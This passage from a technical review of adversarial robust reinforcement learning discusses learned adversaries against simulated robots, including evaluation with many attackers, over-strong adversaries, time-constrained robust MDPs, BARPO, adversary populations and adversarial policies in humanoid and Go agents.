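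The gap between the bound and the true value is usually unknown, but some games are small enough to compute it exactly. In Liar's Dice and a small version of poker, Timbers and colleagues' learned opponents won between 86% and 99.6% of what a perfect opponent could win. In a larger poker game, they won 98.9% against a player that acts at random, but only 69% against one that always calls. A specialized poker method won 99.1% against the player that always calls and 64.6% against the random one. A single type of adversary can thus miss about a third of the possible damage, even against a very simple policy.

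### Agents that looked robust until 2021

Zhang and colleagues produced the best-known case of a stronger adversary overturning earlier results. They studied observation attacks, capping the error in each reading at 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the robot. They compared their learned adversary with five older attacks, including random noise, Robust Sarsa, and the critic attack, which uses the network that estimates future return to pick a harmful reading at each step.

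Some of the tested agents had trained against the critic attack, following a 2018 method by Anay Pattanaik and colleagues. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. For comparison, the last column gives the result for agents trained by PPO without an adversary.

| Task | No attack | Critic attack | Worst of the five older attacks | Learned adversary | PPO agent, learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
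| Hopper | 2,755 | 2,681 | 1,219 | 291 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,058 | 4,058 | 1,713 | 733 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 3,469 | 3,469 | 1,289 | −672 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,241 | 5,440 | 1,465 | 447 | −660 |

The critic attack lowered the Hopper agent's score by 74 points, and the learned adversary lowered it by 2,464. On Hopper and Walker2d, agents trained against the critic attack were less robust than agents trained without an adversary. For Walker2d and Ant, the paper prints identical means and standard deviations with and without the critic attack, which may be a copying error, but the learned adversary's results don't depend on those figures. Pattanaik and colleagues mainly wanted robustness to changed physical parameters, so the collapse under observation attacks refutes less of their work than it may appear to.

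Defenses that make the policy smooth, so that similar readings lead to similar actions, held up better but also looked weaker than they had under older attacks. On Ant, such an agent scored 3,412 points under the worst older attack and 2,511 under the learned adversary. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes results like these as the reason researchers began to train against learned adversaries.

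Zhang and colleagues alternated updates to the agent and the adversary, as in RARL, but this was not always enough. On Ant, their basic agent earned a return of 4,894 without an attack and 33 against the fresh adversaries. When they gave the policy a memory of past readings and added a smoothness penalty, the return under attack rose to 3,765.

They trained 100 to 200 learned adversaries against each agent and reported the most damaging one. They call this adversary "optimal", in quotation marks, because a neural network only approximates the theoretical optimum. In 5 of the 28 comparisons in their full results, Robust Sarsa did more damage than the learned adversary, so the approximation had missed a stronger attack. In 4 of those 5, the agent had trained against a learned adversary. The search therefore seems to have been least reliable for the agents whose robustness was most important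 to the paper's argument.

These numbers don't carry over directly to adversaries that push the robot. The RARL adversary on Hopper chooses only two force components, so it has less to learn than one that falsifies 11 readings.

### The 2026 test with 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues reimplemented five published defenses, added their own, and attacked each agent with 2,328 learned adversaries, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues' alternating method earned 5,401 without an attack and 343 against the strongest attacker. The 2021 paper reported 5,417 and 2,170, but the results are not directly comparable because the 2026 agents trained for 2 million steps instead of 5 million, with different code and a newer version of the simulator. The return of WocaR-RL, a defense that trains an extra network to estimate the worst case, fell from 5,666 to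 −89. The alternating method and WocaR-RL had the highest returns of the six defenses without an attack and the lowest under attack. A smoothness defense's return fell only from 4,903 to 3,796.

The method that Andam and colleagues propose had the best result under attack on all three robots in their own paper, so an independent test of that ranking would be useful. Their findings about attackers don't depend on it. They trained 432 versions of PA-AD, each with different settings, against six defenses, and listed the most damaging 5% for each defense. The lists overlapped little, so an attacker tuned against one agent can be weak against another. On Walker2d, one agent scored at least 4,701 points against 600 adversaries of the type used by Zhang and colleagues, but only 1,624 against Robust Sarsa. Testing with only those 600 would have overestimated the agent's worst-case return by about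 3,000 points.

Averaging over attackers also misleads. In one comparison of five agents, the mean and the median both favored an agent that some attackers reduced almost to zero. Andam and colleagues recommend using the agent's minimum score, or its average score against the few percent of attackers that hurt it most. Testing this thoroughly takes a lot of compute, about 8,300 CPU-hours per robot for six methods.

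### More updates for the adversary

The obvious remedy for an undertrained adversary is to update it several times for each protagonist update. If the adversary stays close to the strongest within the budget, each protagonist update improves a return close to the worst case. Liu and colleagues show that training both agents at the same speed may never converge, whether the updates alternate or happen together. They prove that when the adversary learns faster, the protagonist converges to the most robust policy in a polynomial number of steps. In their experiments on a small poker game and simulated sumo, this training was more stable and produced less exploitable policies. A typical ratio is three adversary updates to one protagonist update. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) includes both this ratio and the usual one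 to one in its comparison.

Each extra adversary update uses simulated experience that the protagonist doesn't learn from. In Andam and colleagues' timings on HalfCheetah, alternating training took 2.1 times as long as ordinary PPO. If an adversary update takes as long as a protagonist update, training with three adversary updates per protagonist update takes about four times as long as ordinary training. If training were limited to 4 million simulated steps, the protagonist would learn from only 1 million of them.

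Extra updates also don't help an adversary whose budget is too small or whose network can't represent the damaging disturbance. Tessler and colleagues found that a faster adversary can even leave the protagonist worse off. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that when the adversary acted from the start of training, the protagonist could not earn any reward. Its training schedule therefore lets the protagonist act alone at first, then has the two agents take turns.

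## When the adversary is too strong

A protagonist that trains against a powerful adversary often gets a low return even when nothing disturbs it. This has three possible explanations, and each requires a different remedy.

The policy may be conservative, meaning that it is optimal against stronger disturbances than it meets in deployment. Hopper's careful gait is the correct choice against pushes of 5 newtons, but it loses 30 points if nothing pushes the robot.

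An adversary that is too strong can make the task infeasible. If it can cancel every motor command, for example, Hopper cannot hop under any policy. All policies then score equally badly, so training cannot improve on any of them.

Or the task may be solvable but unlearnable in practice. A good policy exists, but the untrained policy almost never earns a reward that would guide it toward that policy, or training settles on a mediocre policy that no small change improves.

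| | Does a policy exist that does well against this adversary? | Does training find it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | yes | yes | match the disturbance to deployment |
| Infeasible | no | there is nothing to find | weaken the disturbance |
| Unlearnable | yes | no | keep the disturbance, change the training |

The nominal return is low in all three cases, so the designer can't identify the cause from it. The designer can try to find a better policy another way, for example by training without the adversary first and adding it later. If the new policy does much better against the full-strength adversary, the task was feasible and the original training failed. If every attempt fails, the task may be infeasible or the search may have been poor. In problems small enough to write down as a table, exact computation can show whether the task is feasible.

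### Worst cases that change at every step

Much of the evidence on conservative policies concerns rectangularity, which lets the adversary pick a new worst case for each state and action. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. A rectangular adversary can change both completely from one step to the next, so the resulting policy prepares for changes that no real pendulum would undergo.

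An invented example shows how an adversary that is too strong can lower performance. A robot arm swings a load ten times, and the load is either heavy or light. A strong motor command earns 1 point with a heavy load and nothing with a light one, a weak command does the reverse, and a medium command earns 0.5 with either. If the load stays the same, the robot can give one medium command, see from the motion which load it has, and choose correctly nine times, earning 9.5 points in the worst case. If the adversary can change the load after seeing each command, it can make every strong or weak command earn nothing, so the robot's best policy is to give ten medium commands, for 5 points. With a real load, whose weight doesn't change between swings, this policy earns 4.5 fewer points per episode than the first.

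Researchers accept this pessimism because rectangularity makes the mathematics manageable. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, says their tractability depends heavily on rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, argues in one section that rectangularity is in some sense the weakest assumption that preserves the useful properties.

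A milder form of rectangularity, called s-rectangularity, makes the adversary choose transitions for each state as a whole instead of separately for each state and action. The protagonist can then benefit from randomizing its actions, and the 2024 review finds that such sets generally give less conservative solutions. This doesn't help the robot arm, because the adversary can still change the load between swings. Linking the transitions in different states requires giving up rectangularity. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives one reason to do so: the resulting uncertainty sets can be narrower.

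Schott and colleagues give an extreme case in a small grid world where one corner holds a reward and certain cells end the episode with a penalty of 1. They compute the robust policy with robust value iteration, a form of dynamic programming that assumes the worst transition at each step. With a rather large uncertainty set, the policy avoids the path to the reward. A failure of learning cannot explain this result, because the algorithm computes values directly instead of learning by trial and error. The policy is conservative if transitions in the real grid are less harmful than the algorithm assumes. If the designer accepts only policies that reach the reward, the disturbance may also be infeasible.

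### Time-constrained robust MDPs

Zouitine and colleagues keep the worst case but limit how fast it can change. They describe the environment by a vector $\psi$ of physical parameters, such as the pendulum's mass and rod length. The same $\psi$ applies in every state, and the adversary may move it only a short distance per step:

$$\|\psi_{t+1} - \psi_t\| \le L$$

This is the rate limit on forces from earlier, applied to the robot's body and surroundings. Since the adversary's options now depend on the current $\psi$, the value of a state depends on it too. With $b$ for the change that the adversary makes, the value satisfies

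$$v(s,\psi) = \max_{\pi} \min_{\|b\| \le L} \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s', \psi + b)\big]$$

where the protagonist draws $a$ from its policy and $s'$ follows from the physics with parameters $\psi + b$. Zouitine and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this form converge, provided that the protagonist can see $\psi$.

A real robot rarely has a sensor for joint friction. Zouitine and colleagues therefore train three versions of the protagonist. The "oracle" version reads $\psi$ directly, the "stacked" version gets the previous state and action as clues to $\psi$, and the "vanilla" version sees only the current state. When $\psi$ is hidden, there may be no optimal policy that depends on the current state alone. For that case, they prove only a bound on how fast the robust objective can drift. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities that shift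 by 0.001 per step, the bound allows a drift of 9.9 per step on a scale of 100, so after eleven steps the allowed drift exceeds the whole scale.

They also argue that the time limit doesn't exclude the solutions of the original problem, because the worst rectangular adversary follows a fixed rule. But a fixed rule can assign a heavy load to one state and a light load to the next, which the time limit forbids. In the robot arm example, the best policy for a constant load differs from the best policy for a changing load.

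Zouitine and colleagues tested the time limit on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They added the limit to RARL, with an adversary that sets parameters, and to M2TD3, a 2022 method that trains for the worst case over physical parameters. The parameters could change by at most $L = 0.001$ per step, so a parameter needs at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. They trained ten protagonists per method for 5 million steps each.

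They then tested each frozen protagonist in two settings. In one, a newly trained adversary changed the parameters, also by at most 0.001 per step. In the other, the parameters stayed constant during each episode, and the test covered a grid of 1,000 combinations. The table gives average scores over the five robots, scaled so that on each robot TD3, an ordinary algorithm trained without disturbance, scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

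| Method | Slowly changing worst case | Worst of 1,000 constant settings | Average of 1,000 constant settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL with time limit, vanilla | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| M2TD3 with time limit, vanilla | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| M2TD3 without time limit, sees $\psi$ | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
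| M2TD3 with time limit, sees $\psi$ | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

The time limit nearly tripled M2TD3's average score across the constant settings and left its worst score about the same. Without the limit, RARL had a lower average score than TD3, which had no robustness training. The two versions that see $\psi$ differ only in the time limit, so comparing them shows its effect especially clearly.

The averages need some caution. Domain randomization has no adversary, yet it matched time-limited RARL against slow changes. High scores on Hopper (5.16) and the two-legged Humanoid (4.02) account for much of time-limited M2TD3's average of 2.90. On Ant, domain randomization scored slightly higher than time-limited M2TD3 (1.58 to 1.52). The slowly changing test also uses the same limit as training, which favors the time-limited methods.

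The gains may not all come from removing conservatism, because a slower adversary is also easier to learn against. Zouitine and colleagues also tested the policies with parameters that changed at random by up to 0.1 per step, 100 times the training limit. If the other methods' policies were only too conservative, they should do relatively better in this test, because they were trained against sudden changes. The time-limited protagonists still did better, which suggests that the other methods did worse partly because learning failed. The test isn't decisive, though, because random changes are milder than worst-case ones.

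### Disturbances that no policy can survive

When every policy earns the same return, updates follow random noise in the data, and the protagonist can finish training no better than it started. This lack of improvement helps distinguish infeasibility from conservatism. A conservative Hopper hops slowly and carefully, while one trained only on an infeasible task may not hop at all.

If the adversary's uncertainty set contains even one environment in which every policy earns zero, and returns are higher in all the others, a perfect adversary chooses that environment every time and the protagonist gets no practice in the rest. A designer can prevent this by allowing only disturbances that some policy can handle.

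The game can be infeasible for reasons other than a large cap on the disturbance. If the disturbance has no cap but carries a penalty $\lambda$, there can be a threshold for $\lambda$ below which the game has no finite value. A disturbance budget that is harmless in most places can also make the game infeasible in a particular spot, for example on a narrow bridge with no detour.

### Tasks that are solvable but too hard to start

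An adversary can be harmless to a trained policy and still prevent training. For example, a robot has to take ten steps without falling and earns a reward only if it completes all ten. An untrained policy survives each undisturbed step with probability 0.8. The adversary disturbs 30% of steps. A trained policy counters every disturbance, but the untrained policy falls whenever it is disturbed, so its chance of surviving a step is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$.

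| | Survival per step | Chance of finishing ten steps | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no adversary | 0.8 | 10.7% | about 1 in 9 |
| Untrained, with adversary | 0.56 | 0.30% | about 1 in 330 |
| Trained, with adversary | 1 | 100% | every try |

In a batch of 100 tries, the undisturbed robot succeeds about 11 times and can learn from what the successes had in common. The disturbed robot has a 74% chance of failing every time, in which case the batch contains no information about which actions are good. Learning is hardest at the start. If the disturbed robot raises its chance of surviving each step from 0.56 to 0.66, it succeeds about once in 64 tries, five times as often as before.

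The adversary's effect depends on the reward function. Suppose the robot earns a point for every step it survives. The untrained policy averages 3.6 points without the adversary and 1.3 with it, so the signal is weaker but still present in every batch. Hopper similarly gives a reward at each step, for forward movement. Such rewards get training started, but they don't guarantee a good final policy.

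### Deceptive stationary points

Training usually improves a policy in small steps, so it stops at any policy that no small change improves. Such a policy, called a stationary point, can be far worse than the best one. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue that a strong adversary that falsifies sensor readings can create more stationary points. These added policies are robust but earn low returns, and Li and colleagues call them deceptive because they mislead training.

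Their theory starts from a special case in which the false readings are too close to the true ones to change the best action. The policy with the highest nominal return then also has the highest worst-case return, so a perfect optimizer could maximize both. Li and colleagues prove that gradient training against the strongest adversary reaches a stationary point, which isn't guaranteed to be the best one.

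They show a trap in an example with two states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. The adversary can make the robot mistake either state for the other. The values below are averages over the two states.

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value without adversary |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.03 |
| B | A | 0.23 |
| B | B | −0.65 |
| A | B | −2.09 |

Suppose the robot starts training with a policy that chooses B in both states. Without an adversary, it can first learn to choose A in state 2, which raises the policy's value to 0.23, and then A in state 1, which raises it to 1.03. With the adversary, the first change is harmful, because the adversary can trick a robot that acts differently in the two states into doing the opposite. This leads toward the worst policy, which has a value of −2.09.

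The robot can avoid that trick by changing its behavior in both states at once. Li and colleagues' formulas put the value of choosing A with the same probability in both states at −0.65 for a probability of 0, about −0.91 for 25%, −0.86 for 50%, −0.31 for 75% and 1.03 for 100%. The robot would have to get worse before it got better, and gradient training doesn't move through worse policies to reach better ones. About a third of starting policies ended in the trap. The best policy is fully robust to this adversary, so the adversary is too strong only in the sense that it can keep training from reaching that policy.

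### BARPO

Li and colleagues' remedy, BARPO, gives the adversary a different goal. Instead of lowering the return, it looks for the false reading that changes the policy's action most:

$$\nu(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde s}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)\big)$$

Here $\tilde s$ ranges over the readings within the error limit. The protagonist then updates to earn more return under those readings. The budget stays the same, but the adversary no longer directly minimizes the protagonist's return, so its effective strength is usually lower. The full method, BAR-PPO, also includes the ordinary training objective without false readings.

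Li and colleagues justify the new goal with a theorem. If an adversary finds its false readings by following the gradient of the return, the damage it does is at least proportional to the KL divergence it causes, up to an error term. Because the theorem assumes an adversary that already attacks the return, it doesn't prove that the reading with the largest divergence is the most damaging one. The case for BARPO therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

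The results are for the median of 17 agents trained per method on each of four robots, with error limits of 0.05 to 0.15. Each table cell gives the nominal return followed by the lowest return under six types of attack.

| Robot | PPO, no adversary | Strongest adversary | Strongest adversary plus ordinary objective | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
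| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,390 / 1,185 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary made the agents much more robust but reduced their nominal return by 32% to 72%. BAR-PPO produced more robust agents with higher nominal return on every robot, so most of that loss was not necessary for robustness, as one would expect if learning had failed.

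The third column separates the effects of BAR-PPO's two components, the ordinary objective and the new adversary. Adding the ordinary objective was enough to restore the nominal return, even with the strongest adversary. The new adversary mostly improved the return under attack, which it roughly tripled on HalfCheetah and more than doubled on Ant, but raised by only 19% on Hopper and 8% on Walker2d. Without the ordinary objective, BARPO still raised the nominal return by 75% to 156% compared with training against the strongest adversary.

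BAR-PPO's lowest return was higher than that of the best of three earlier defenses by 4% on Hopper, 154% on Walker2d, 40% on HalfCheetah and 20% on Ant. These figures depend on six types of attack, and Andam and colleagues' test with 2,328 attackers suggests that a wider search could lower them. The error limit rose gradually from zero over the first three quarters of training, so the results don't show how BARPO would do if it trained against a full-strength adversary from the start.

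These findings concern false sensor readings and don't carry over directly to an adversary that pushes the robot or changes its mass. Li and colleagues explain that a policy can resist false readings by acting similarly in similar states, but this smoothness doesn't guarantee robustness to changed physics, where the robot sees the true state and the disturbance comes after its decision. BARPO's adversary has no obvious counterpart in that setting. The argument that the best nominal policy is also the most robust one also fails for physical disturbances. Hopper's fast gait is better without pushes but its careful gait is better under strong ones, so better training wouldn't remove the trade-off. Even for sensor errors, the argument is at best approximate in robot control, where the best motor command usually shifts slightly whenever a joint angle changes.

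### When caution is worth its price

Defenders of strong adversaries can reply that caution is an acceptable drawback when the real disturbance may be large. Even if a policy never needs its robustness, it is still worth having if nobody could rule out such a disturbance beforehand.

The reply can be made exact when there is an estimate of how often the disturbance occurs. Let $c$ be the nominal return that the cautious policy gives up, and $g$ the return it gains over the bolder policy when the disturbance happens. If it happens in a fraction $q$ of episodes, caution pays on average when

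$$q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Hopper's careful gait scores 30 points less than the fast gait when there is no push. Under a push of 5 newtons it scores 10 more, so it is worth using only if more than 75% of episodes contain such a push. Under a push of 20 newtons it earns 30 while the fast gait earns −100, a gain of $g = 130$, so it is worth using if at least 19% of episodes contain the push. A more harmful disturbance can therefore be rarer and still justify the careful gait. If a fall would destroy the robot, the reward should include a penalty for that, which makes $g$ larger.

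Zouitine and colleagues' results give this reply some support. Among the versions of M2TD3 that observed $\psi$, the one without the time limit scored 1.31 in the worst constant setting, against 0.39 for the one with it. The more cautious training may have protected the agent where conditions were worst, although both scores varied between runs by about 1.

The reply fails for disturbances that cannot occur. A load that changes weight between swings has $q = 0$, so no matter how much harm it would do, preparing for it is justified only if that also protects against disturbances that can occur.

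Training against a strong adversary also fails when another policy is better both with and without the disturbance. On Ant, the agent trained against the strongest adversary earns 3,672 points less than PPO in nominal return and 4,755 more under the worst attack, so it beats PPO on average only if such attacks occur in more than 44% of episodes. For BAR-PPO, the threshold is 6%. BAR-PPO also earns more than that agent under attack, so the agent's lower nominal return brings no extra protection, at least against the attacks Li and colleagues tried.

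## Overfitting to one adversary

A protagonist trained against an adversary of well-chosen strength may still learn to counter only that adversary's particular behavior, and so do badly against others with the same disturbance budget. This failure is called adversary overfitting, and making the adversary stronger or weaker doesn't fix it.

### A game with two winds

A robot walks along a ridge in a wind that blows from the north or the south, always with the full force the budget allows. The robot chooses a posture before it sets out and keeps it for the whole episode.

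| | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 |
| Stay upright | 6 | 6 |

If the wind always blows from the north in training, the robot's best response is to lean north, which earns a return of 10. The same policy earns 0, its worst-case return, when the wind blows from the south. The training return doesn't show this weakness, even though the training adversary used its whole budget.

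If both players keep learning, each adapts to the other's last choice:

1. The wind blows from the north, and the robot learns to lean north. It earns 10.
2. The adversary switches to a south wind, and the robot earns 0.
3. The robot learns to lean south and earns 10.
4. The adversary switches back to a north wind. The robot earns 0, and the sequence starts again.

This cycling doesn't end with more rounds, because when the wind comes from a known side, leaning gets a reward of 10 and staying upright gets only 6.

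Yet staying upright has the highest worst-case reward, 6. Suppose the robot leans north with probability $p$, leans south with probability $q$ and stays upright with probability $u$. Its expected reward is $10p + 6u$ in a north wind and $10q + 6u$ in a south wind. The lower of these can't exceed their average, $5(p+q) + 6u$, which is below 6 unless $u = 1$. Choosing a side by coin toss, for example, gives an expected reward of only 5 in either wind.

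The robot learns to stay upright only if it meets both winds during training. If a fraction $w$ of episodes has a north wind, leaning north earns $10w$ on average and leaning south earns $10(1-w)$. Staying upright earns 6 in either wind, so it is the best response when $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Even then, the solution is unstable, because the adversary does equally well with either wind against an upright robot and has no incentive to keep them balanced. If it drifts to a north wind in 70% of episodes, leaning north earns 7 on average, and the robot gives up its safe upright posture to lean north.

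### Telling overfitting from weakness and cycling

The frozen-protagonist test can expose all three problems but doesn't show which one caused the failure. To find the cause, a designer can save copies of both players throughout training, repeat the training with other random seeds, and play every protagonist against every adversary.

| | Weak adversary | Overfitting | Cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
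| Training adversary against protagonists from other runs | little harm | great harm | great harm |
| Protagonist against its latest adversary | high return | high return | high after its own update, low after the adversary's |
| Protagonist against its earlier adversaries | high return | usually high | low against some that it used to beat |
| What helps | more force or skill | more varied opponents | keeping old opponents in training |

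The problems can occur together, as in the wind game, where each turn of the cycle is a new case of overfitting and the return swings between 10 and 0. *UACER* (2025), which proposes a method for stabilizing adversarial training, tests the protagonist on altered dynamics every five rounds and averages the percentage drop from one test to the next. This measure could reveal such swings, and a large average drop suggests forgetting, although unstable learning could also cause it.

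### The argument against a single adversary

Eugene Vinitsky, Yuqing Du and colleagues make the case for training against several adversaries in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. Their argument has four steps:

1. In its general form, the worst-case game lets each player choose a distribution over policies and draw one policy from it. If each player must commit to a single policy, an equilibrium may not exist. The wind game has none, because whichever posture and wind are chosen, one of the players can gain by switching.
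2. Most earlier methods nevertheless search for one protagonist and one adversary.
3. The usual adversary networks, whether deterministic or random, can't represent a strong, steady wind from an unknown side.
4. The protagonist therefore doesn't prepare for such a wind, even though the budget allows it, and a new adversary can exploit the gap.

The first two steps concern the difference between these objectives, where $p$ and $q$ are now distributions over policies:

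$$\max_{p} \min_{q} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p,\, \nu \sim q}\big[J(\pi,\nu)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} \; J(\pi,\nu)$$

The third step depends on when the randomness enters. An adversary that draws its forces from a normal (Gaussian) distribution contributes the factor on the left to the probability of an episode with forces $f_1, \dots, f_T$. A group of $n$ adversaries, one of which acts in each episode, contributes the factor on the right:

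$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\big(f_t;\, \mu(s_t), \sigma^2\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\big(f_t;\, \mu_i(s_t), \sigma^2\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density, $\mu$ the mean force in a given state and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The single adversary draws a new gust at each step. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 newton, the average force over 100 steps has a standard deviation of 0.1 newton, so a steady wind of 1 newton is ten standard deviations away and practically never occurs. With two adversaries, one for each side, one of them is drawn once per episode and its wind lasts for the whole episode.

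This step can fail because the adversary sees the state. On the pendulum, for example, the RARL adversary pushes the pole further in whichever direction it already leans. A single adversary policy can therefore push north in some episodes and south in others if an early gust visibly changes the robot's posture. The argument is strongest when the protagonist counters the wind so well that its posture shows no visible change.

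### Several adversaries and the swap test

Vinitsky and colleagues' method, RAP (Robustness via Adversary Populations), starts several adversaries from different random weights. At the start of each episode, it picks one uniformly at random to add a small action to the protagonist's motor commands. Each adversary learns only from the episodes in which it plays. RAP relies on the random starting weights and noise in the updates to make the adversaries differ, since nothing in their rewards does so.

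The wind game shows that a group of adversaries isn't automatically enough to prevent overfitting. The adversaries also need to differ, and the mix needs to be balanced. With one north wind and one south wind, the robot's best reply is to stay upright. With two north winds and one south wind, leaning north earns 6.7 on average, so the robot leans again.

To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random seed, with 20 trials per pairing. In the runs with one adversary, each protagonist earned a high return against its own adversary and a very poor one against the adversary from any other seed. Since the same adversaries greatly reduced the returns of other protagonists, weak adversaries can't be the main explanation for the high returns, and the protagonists had overfitted to the adversaries they trained against.

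In the runs with three adversaries, the protagonists held up against the adversaries from other seeds. Passing this swap test is weaker evidence than failing it would be, because each score averages over three adversaries, which can hide one that does serious harm, and because those adversaries had learned to attack a different protagonist. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the groups of three might contain weaker adversaries, but they rely on tests with altered robots to argue otherwise.

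### Returns on altered robots

These tests change the robot's physics and use no adversary. The validation set, which Vinitsky and colleagues also used to choose training settings, varies torso mass and overall friction. The held-out set has eight combinations in which some parts, such as the foot or the floor, have high friction and others low. The figures are average returns over ten seeds. The last column gives results for domain randomization, which trained directly on the validation set's mass and friction ranges.

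| Robot and test set | No adversary | 1 | 3 | 5 | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, held out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
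| Ant, held out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

On Hopper, training against a single adversary lowered the validation return by 7%, while training against three raised it by 73%. The single adversary still nearly doubled the held-out return. The gain from three adversaries varied across the eight held-out combinations. On five of them, the return was between 2,080 and 2,240, compared with at most 1,200 with one adversary. On the other three, it was about 600, barely more than the 550 to 560 without an adversary, while domain randomization reached about 1,700.

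On HalfCheetah, training against five adversaries scored 13% higher than training against one on both sets, but the results were less consistent. Across the eight held-out combinations, the standard deviations ranged from 260 to 730 with one adversary and from 790 to 1,250 with five.

The Ant results give the argument little support. Three adversaries beat one by 1.3% on validation and 2% on the held-out set, and five did no better than one on the held-out set. The held-out average also combines two very different groups of results. On four combinations, every method earned more than 5,200, and three adversaries beat one by about 200 points. On the other four, every method earned less than 1,400, and a single adversary did better than three adversaries in three of the four cases.

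On Hopper, the held-out return rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then roughly declined as it grew toward eleven, where the computers ran out of memory. Vinitsky and colleagues had expected the benefit of adding adversaries to shrink, because all the adversaries share a fixed amount of training data. With a batch of 100,000 steps, each adversary learns from about 33,000 steps if there are three and about 9,000 if there are eleven. The protagonist may then learn to exploit poorly trained adversaries, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not test whether this causes the decline.

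### Why several adversaries might help

Pinto and colleagues also tested on Hopper and HalfCheetah but found a single adversary helpful. Vinitsky and colleagues conjecture that the results differ because RARL's adversary applies forces to body parts that the designers chose with care. The conjecture is plausible, since an adversary with two well-placed forces has less to learn and benefits from the designers' knowledge of the robot's weak points. But RARL also used TRPO and updated the players in turn, while RAP used PPO and updated them together, so comparing the two papers can't establish the cause.

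Vinitsky and colleagues also admit that they have no compelling theory of why several adversaries help, but they offer two possibilities. The group may approximate the random mixture of policies that the general game requires, as in the wind example. Or a larger group may be more likely to contain one strong adversary, in which case RAP would be fixing weak adversaries rather than overfitting. The swap test is some evidence against the second possibility, because the single adversaries were strong enough to defeat protagonists from other runs.

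They suggest an experiment that would help decide, in which a single adversary gets a source of randomness as an extra input. With one random number per episode, for example, it could blow from the north when the number is high and from the south when it is low. If this worked as well as a group, the mixture would be the likely explanation. Some of the gain might also arise because each of three adversaries gets only a third of the data, which may make it less skilled and therefore easier to learn from. Training one adversary on a third of the data would show how much of the gain comes from that.

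### Repairing a policy against one opponent

Overfitting also appears when someone tries to repair a policy that an adversary has beaten. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied a game between two simulated humanoid robots, in which a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversary is the blocker, limited only by what its body can do. An ordinary blocker, trained together with the runner, won just under half the games. An adversary trained against the same runner, which was no longer learning, won about 87% without standing up or touching the runner. It lay on the ground in odd positions, and seeing them made the runner fall. When the researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical position, the runner beat this adversary in 99% of games.

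Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Another runner trained against each opponent in half its episodes, and it lost 57% of its games against the ordinary blocker, up from 48% before this training.

Finally, the researchers froze the repaired runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, so the repair hadn't raised the runner's worst-case win rate. But they won differently, by lying flat and tripping the runner, which takes physical contact. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Gleave takes this change as a sign that the repaired runners are meaningfully more robust, since confusing them no longer works, but adds that other failures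 may remain undiscovered.

The runner that can't see does better than the normal runner against the adversary but worse against the ordinary blocker, so neither runner is stronger overall. Alternating training can cycle when policies are related in this way, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### More rounds of training

If one repair isn't enough, a designer can keep alternating between attack and repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) did this for nine rounds with KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go with a known weakness in judging groups of stones that form a ring. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

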